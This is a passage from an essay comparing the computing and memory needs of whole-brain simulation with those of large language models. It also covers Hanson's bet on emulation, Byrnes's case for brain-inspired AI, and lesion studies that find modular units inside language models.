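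The gap between processor speed and data transfer speed is widening. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processor speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which memory supplies data has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which chips exchange data 1.4-fold. At those rates, over a decade processors become 243 times faster, memory about 10 times faster and the links between chips about 5 times faster. Memory size has also grown more slowly than processor speed. A single modern GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain of simple neurons, but storing the model would take four to eight of them.

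A human-scale model needs thousands of processors partly because it takes up so much memory. CerebroSim's whole-brain model doesn't fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes. These nodes have to exchange spikes constantly. The messages are small, averaging 357 bytes, but the links between nodes work efficiently only for packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore combine messages heading in the same direction. They also use the time that spikes spend travelling along axons. A spike that won't arrive for another 50 time steps can travel between nodes while the processors work on something else.

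Izhikevich's program saved memory by generating each neuron's connections from a formula whenever it needed them, instead of storing the synapses. Feng and colleagues tested a similar method with a more compact index on less than 1% of the brain, and together these cut memory use to 22% of the original. But generating connections this way only works if they are random and fixed. A model that learns has to store what it has learned, and an emulation has to store the wiring of a particular brain. Kurzweil's short genetic recipe can't replace that data, for the same reason.

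Specialised chips are another way around the problem. They place memory next to the circuits that use it and compute only when spikes arrive. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 1% of the neurons and 0.1% of the synapses in a human brain.

### Savings from modules and from simpler neurons

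A simpler neuron needs fewer operations per update, and often fewer updates. Dividing the brain into modules reduces the data that processors have to exchange, but it doesn't change any of the four numbers in the formula, because the simulation still has to update every neuron and synapse. It may also allow a modeller to leave out or replace some of the parts.

CerebroSim measures the first benefit. Its program runs as about 295,000 separate processes, each simulating a small piece of the brain. Because most pieces are not directly connected, each process sends its spikes to only about 19,000 others on average, or 6%. The true share could be higher, since the wiring comes from scans that may miss weak connections. Sending spikes only where they are needed, together with better scheduling of messages, made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than a standard method that sends every spike to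 every process. The sparse connections between distant pieces also shortened the index of synapses, which reduced memory use by about a third.

Leaving out parts of the brain reduces a simulation's computation only by the amount those parts need. Removing parts that account for 90% of the computation would reduce the total tenfold. To match the 87,000-fold difference in computation between a Fugaku neuron and a point neuron, a modeller would have to remove parts that account for more than 99.998% of the total. Leaving out the cerebellum would remove about four-fifths of the neurons but, by the counts in the models above, only about 5% of the synapses.

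| Change | What it reduces | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|
| From hundreds of compartments per neuron to five | Operations | 6,500-fold |
| From five compartments to a point neuron | Operations | 13-fold |
| From five compartments to a point neuron | Memory | 2-fold |
| Sending spikes only where they are needed, in combined messages | Running time | 1.6- to 3.6-fold |
| Storing no index entries for missing connections | Memory | 1.5-fold |
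| Removing parts that account for 90% of the cost | Everything | 10-fold |

Replacing modules could save much more if each replacement took far less computation than simulating the neurons it replaced, as Kurzweil expects. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of groups of neurons needs a thousandth of the operations and less than a hundredth of the memory of a model of spiking neurons. Clear boundaries make a replacement easier to build and test, but the saving still depends on whether a few variables can summarise what happens inside the module.

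In practice, simpler neurons save less time than the operation count suggests. Lu and Feng's whole-brain model simulated about 2,600 to 4,700 times as many neurons per second of computing as the Fugaku model, after adjusting for how much slower than real time each ran. The two ran on different machines, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it is well below the 87,000 suggested by the operation count. A point neuron still has all its synapses, which the computer must store and fetch.

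Whether simpler neurons or modular wiring saves more therefore depends on how detailed the model already is. In a model with hundreds of compartments per neuron, reducing that detail saves thousands of times more than any division of the brain into modules. Once each neuron is modelled as a single point, little arithmetic is left to save, and further gains have to come mainly from storing and moving less data. Even a threefold gain from modular wiring can then matter more than simplifying the neurons further.

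## Does human-level cognition require simulating a brain?

Hanson's *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* compares two ways of building a machine that can do what people do. Programmers could look for algorithms that replace everything useful a brain does, or they could model what each type of brain cell does with its signals, scan a brain and run the copy. Hanson bet that the second approach would need simpler models.

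### Hanson's bet

Hanson had two reasons to doubt that ordinary AI would succeed before brain simulation. First, brain cells seemed to do simple jobs in the parts that engineers had already imitated, which handle the first stages of sight and hearing. Second, people do a huge range of tasks, while AI at the time did only a few. Doing them all might take a complicated system, even if a simple program could do each one. He thought that anyone who expected ordinary AI to succeed first had to believe that intelligence is essentially simple and brain cells are essentially complex.

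The bet looks good if taken literally. Spieler and colleagues' ELM neuron uses 8,104 parameters to copy a detailed model of a large cortical cell. Moonshot AI's large language model Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card.

But Hanson also took the bet to show which route would be easier, and so far he has been wrong. Belkin points out in *Lena, or the road not taken* that machine learning has led to digital intelligence and brain measurement has not. Hanson had assumed that to replace a brain with ordinary AI, people would have to understand its abilities well enough to find the algorithms themselves. Kimi K3's developers instead wrote a program, far shorter than the model itself, that adjusts the model's 2.8 trillion numbers until it predicts text well, and then rewards it for completing tasks. A fairly simple method can therefore produce complicated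 intelligence.

Emulation also turned out to need much more than a good model of a cell. Modellers of the worm have lacked measurements, not computing power, and Ghafourpour and colleagues' fast neuron models needed data from each cell.

### What AI does without a brain model

The units in a language model add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the total. They have no dendrites, spikes or neuromodulators. Yet in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

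In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more of the reward-based training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it scored 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, when it could use tools such as web search. Kimi's announcement gives a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of realistic command-line tasks.

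The announcement also describes a test that required some research judgement. The model had to make a simulated human body with 402 muscle components walk. It ran experiments, diagnosed problems and revised the controller until the body, which had been collapsing within seconds, could walk for 11.2 seconds. When changing the rewards didn't improve the arm movements, the model tested how the simulator responded instead.

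The same model scored only 34.6% on GDP.pdf, a test of understanding PDFs, though Metro Libre reports that it still did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. So these systems can answer most of a set of expert questions and still fail about two-thirds of a test on reading documents.

### The computation behind each word

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, because nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts and the model uses only 16 of them at a time. It needs about 2 × 104 billion, or 2.1 × 10¹¹, operations per token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives its speed as 62 tokens a second, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per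 second (FLOP/s).

| What is running | FLOP/s | Compared with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, writing one answer | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's abilities | 10¹⁵ | 78 times |
| Human brain made of point neurons | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2,000 times |
| Human brain at the Fugaku model's level of detail | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 170 million times |

The comparison favors the language model in some ways. Its operations use less precise numbers than most scientific simulations do. The count also omits the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which can add a lot when the text is very long. And a brain controls a body while it thinks. But correcting for these differences would not close a 170-million-fold gap. If a model like this can do much of a person's desk work, that work doesn't require anything close to a detailed brain simulation.

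Dividing a system into parts, as Kimi K3 is divided into experts, can also save arithmetic. Kimi K3 would need 27 times as many operations if it used every parameter for every token. Event-driven brain simulators save work similarly, by skipping synapses where no spike arrives. Neither method saves much memory, because any part might be needed next. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, roughly a thousandth of the lower estimate for a brain of point neurons.

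### Training

Training happens once, before anyone uses the model, and takes far more computation. A common rule is six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model that used 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model card *MiMo V2.5 Pro* gives 42 billion parameters and 27 trillion tokens for a newer open model, for a total of about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Neither total includes the later, reward-based training.

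At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, and training the newer model took about seven times as many. If a brain instead performs 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would perform more than three times as many operations in 30 years as the training took.

The difference in data is much larger. If a child hears 100 million words by its early teens, the newer model trained on roughly 200,000 times as much language. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because evolution had already shaped the child's brain. The neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* that researchers still debate whether to count those hundreds of millions of years of evolution as training.

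### Copying the algorithm without the mess

Since people learn from much less text than language models do, engineers might still gain from copying how the brain learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that they could do so without working out its biology.

Byrnes accepts much of the argument that biology is a tangle of interactions. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on physics that no designer would have used, and Byrnes expects neurons to affect one another in dozens of minor ways that evolution sometimes exploits. A dendrite, for example, is also a spring. He doubts that scientists will, in the foreseeable future, explain exactly how even the simplest worm's nervous system works.

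Byrnes thinks that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and write ordinary code that does the same. Biologists have studied the lobster's stomach circuit for decades without fully explaining it. But its job is to produce a rhythm, which he says he could do in one line of code.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain. In his view, it runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that finds patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards. If some odd feature of its cells helps with this, there must be an understandable reason why, and a programmer could get the same benefit without simulating the cells. He guesses that removing the brain's glia would disrupt many of its computations, but that if glia had never existed, evolution would have found another way to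 do the same things.

He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain inborn instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, in which case no short description would capture it. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons, because engineers know which human abilities they want to reproduce, while any detail in the worm might be an accident or might matter once every five generations.

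The lobster example is less convincing than it first appears, because how simple a circuit's function is depends on how much of it one needs to reproduce. A line of code can produce a steady rhythm, but a device that replaced the circuit in a living lobster would also have to respond to the many chemicals that change the rhythm.

Language models support part of Byrnes's argument, because a fairly simple training method gave them a wide range of abilities that nobody programmed one by one. They don't show that the cortex learns in a similar way. They also differ from the readable code he had in mind, because people can understand the training program but the network it produces is very hard to interpret.

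### What the models owe to people

Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they relied on knowledge that human brains had already produced. Their abilities therefore don't show that a machine could have reached the same level in a world without people. But people also get most of their knowledge from others, and a model that relied on people for its training data can still run without simulating a single neuron.

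Some systems have also learned by methods other than imitation. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and Go and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. Moonshot credits Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains to reward-based training across hundreds of kinds of task. Reward-based training works best where a program can check the answer, so models may depend more on human examples in fields where success is hard to measure.

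Other critics doubt that these systems think at all. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that they "do not understand anything". Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist at Newcastle University, said that they can't reason as a brain does and that adding biological detail would help. If reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems in many steps, the Olympiad results count against Ramaswamy's view. Cobb may mean a kind of understanding that no test score can measure, but a machine could lack that and still perform tasks as well as a person.

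Ramaswamy may be right that some biology would help. His team found in preliminary work that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. The team has also suggested giving networks the kind of information that neuromodulators provide, so that they can keep learning as brains do. Both ideas represent biology with a few extra variables, without simulating molecules.

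The objection that a language model doesn't reproduce any particular person is correct, as the diary example showed. Copying a person would still require emulation. In a comment under his essay, Byrnes doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to preserve someone's personality, because he suspects that too many circuits, especially in the brainstem, depend on details the scan would miss. He therefore expects human-level AI to arrive before anyone can copy a mind.

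Language models may also match people's answers without producing them in the same way. This doesn't matter for a functional replacement as long as the answers stay good, but two systems that have given the same answers on every test so far may give different ones on the next. Researchers can at least look for what causes a model's answers, because they can read and change every number in an open model. Several groups have used this access to test whether language models develop specialised parts, as brains do.

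### Looking for a language network

In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tested 18 language models with the method neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and picked out the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences. They then switched those units off in ten of the models.

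A language model normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With its language units switched off, one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" instead. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units usually left the sentence intact. The method worked less well for other abilities. Only three models had units that seemed specialised for demanding reasoning, and only four for thinking about other people's minds.

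In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for those two abilities in 16 models, five of which also handled images. Switching off the supposed social or mathematical units did no more harm than switching off random ones. The mathematical units mattered more for social questions than the social units did. Either the models had no separate parts for these abilities, or looking for the most active units was a poor way to find them.

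### Finding the neurons that change the answer

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect the answer, however active they are. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how much a small change in its activity shifts the model's preference between the two answers. If the activity differs by 2 and each unit of activity shifts the preference by 0.3, the estimated contribution is 0.6.

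Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They sorted the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

They then disrupted one task's top neurons by swapping in their activity from the other problem in the pair, and measured the effect on the other tasks.

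| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain (percentage points) | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

These are double dissociations like the ones neuropsychologists look for in patients, but the damage is far more precise than that caused by a stroke. The division also seems to accompany the ability to reason. GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

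Brains may have evolved modules partly to save energy or wiring, but a language model's training doesn't penalise it for using more neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that using separate neurons for different skills keeps learning one skill from overwriting another. That would fit Kashtan and Alon's finding that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share subproblems. Predicting text likewise requires many skills in constantly changing combinations.

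### How separate are the parts?

Han and colleagues' results concern a tiny fraction of each model, and the rest may be much less specialised. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that removing the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar reduced performance by 5.3%, compared with 1% for the same number of random units. When they removed 5% of the units, the figures were 15.2% and 12.7%, so the choice of units mattered less when the lesion was larger.

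The answer also depends on how researchers define a part. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five language models for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that can do a task when the rest of the model is disrupted. The circuits for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with those for reasoning and factual knowledge, but they also overlapped little with one another, so there was no single language network. A division between language and the other abilities appeared only when the team tested each circuit on other tasks. Circuits for one language task did better on other language tasks than on reasoning or knowledge tasks.

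Multilingual models keep some languages partly separate. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing two features specific to one language impaired a model's performance in that language and hardly affected the others. English was an exception, possibly because the model's general concepts are entangled with it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in 17 models. Damaging units selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but damaging units selective for English clearly hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The results for English also changed with the method used to choose the units.

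The divisions in these models resemble those in the brain, so similar divisions can arise without axons, energy limits or any other biology. But the models aren't fully independent evidence that intelligence has to be organised this way, because they learned from human writing, which may already reflect how human minds divide up the work.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) connects the models' parts to the brain more directly. A language model's internal activity can help predict brain scans of people listening to or reading the same text. These predictions became much worse, especially in the brain's language areas, when about 1% of the parameters were removed from a core that all the model's languages share. Removing parameters important to only one language worsened the predictions less. But predicting a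 scan is a much easier test than the one cochlear implants have passed, and nobody has yet used part of a language model to replace a damaged language area.
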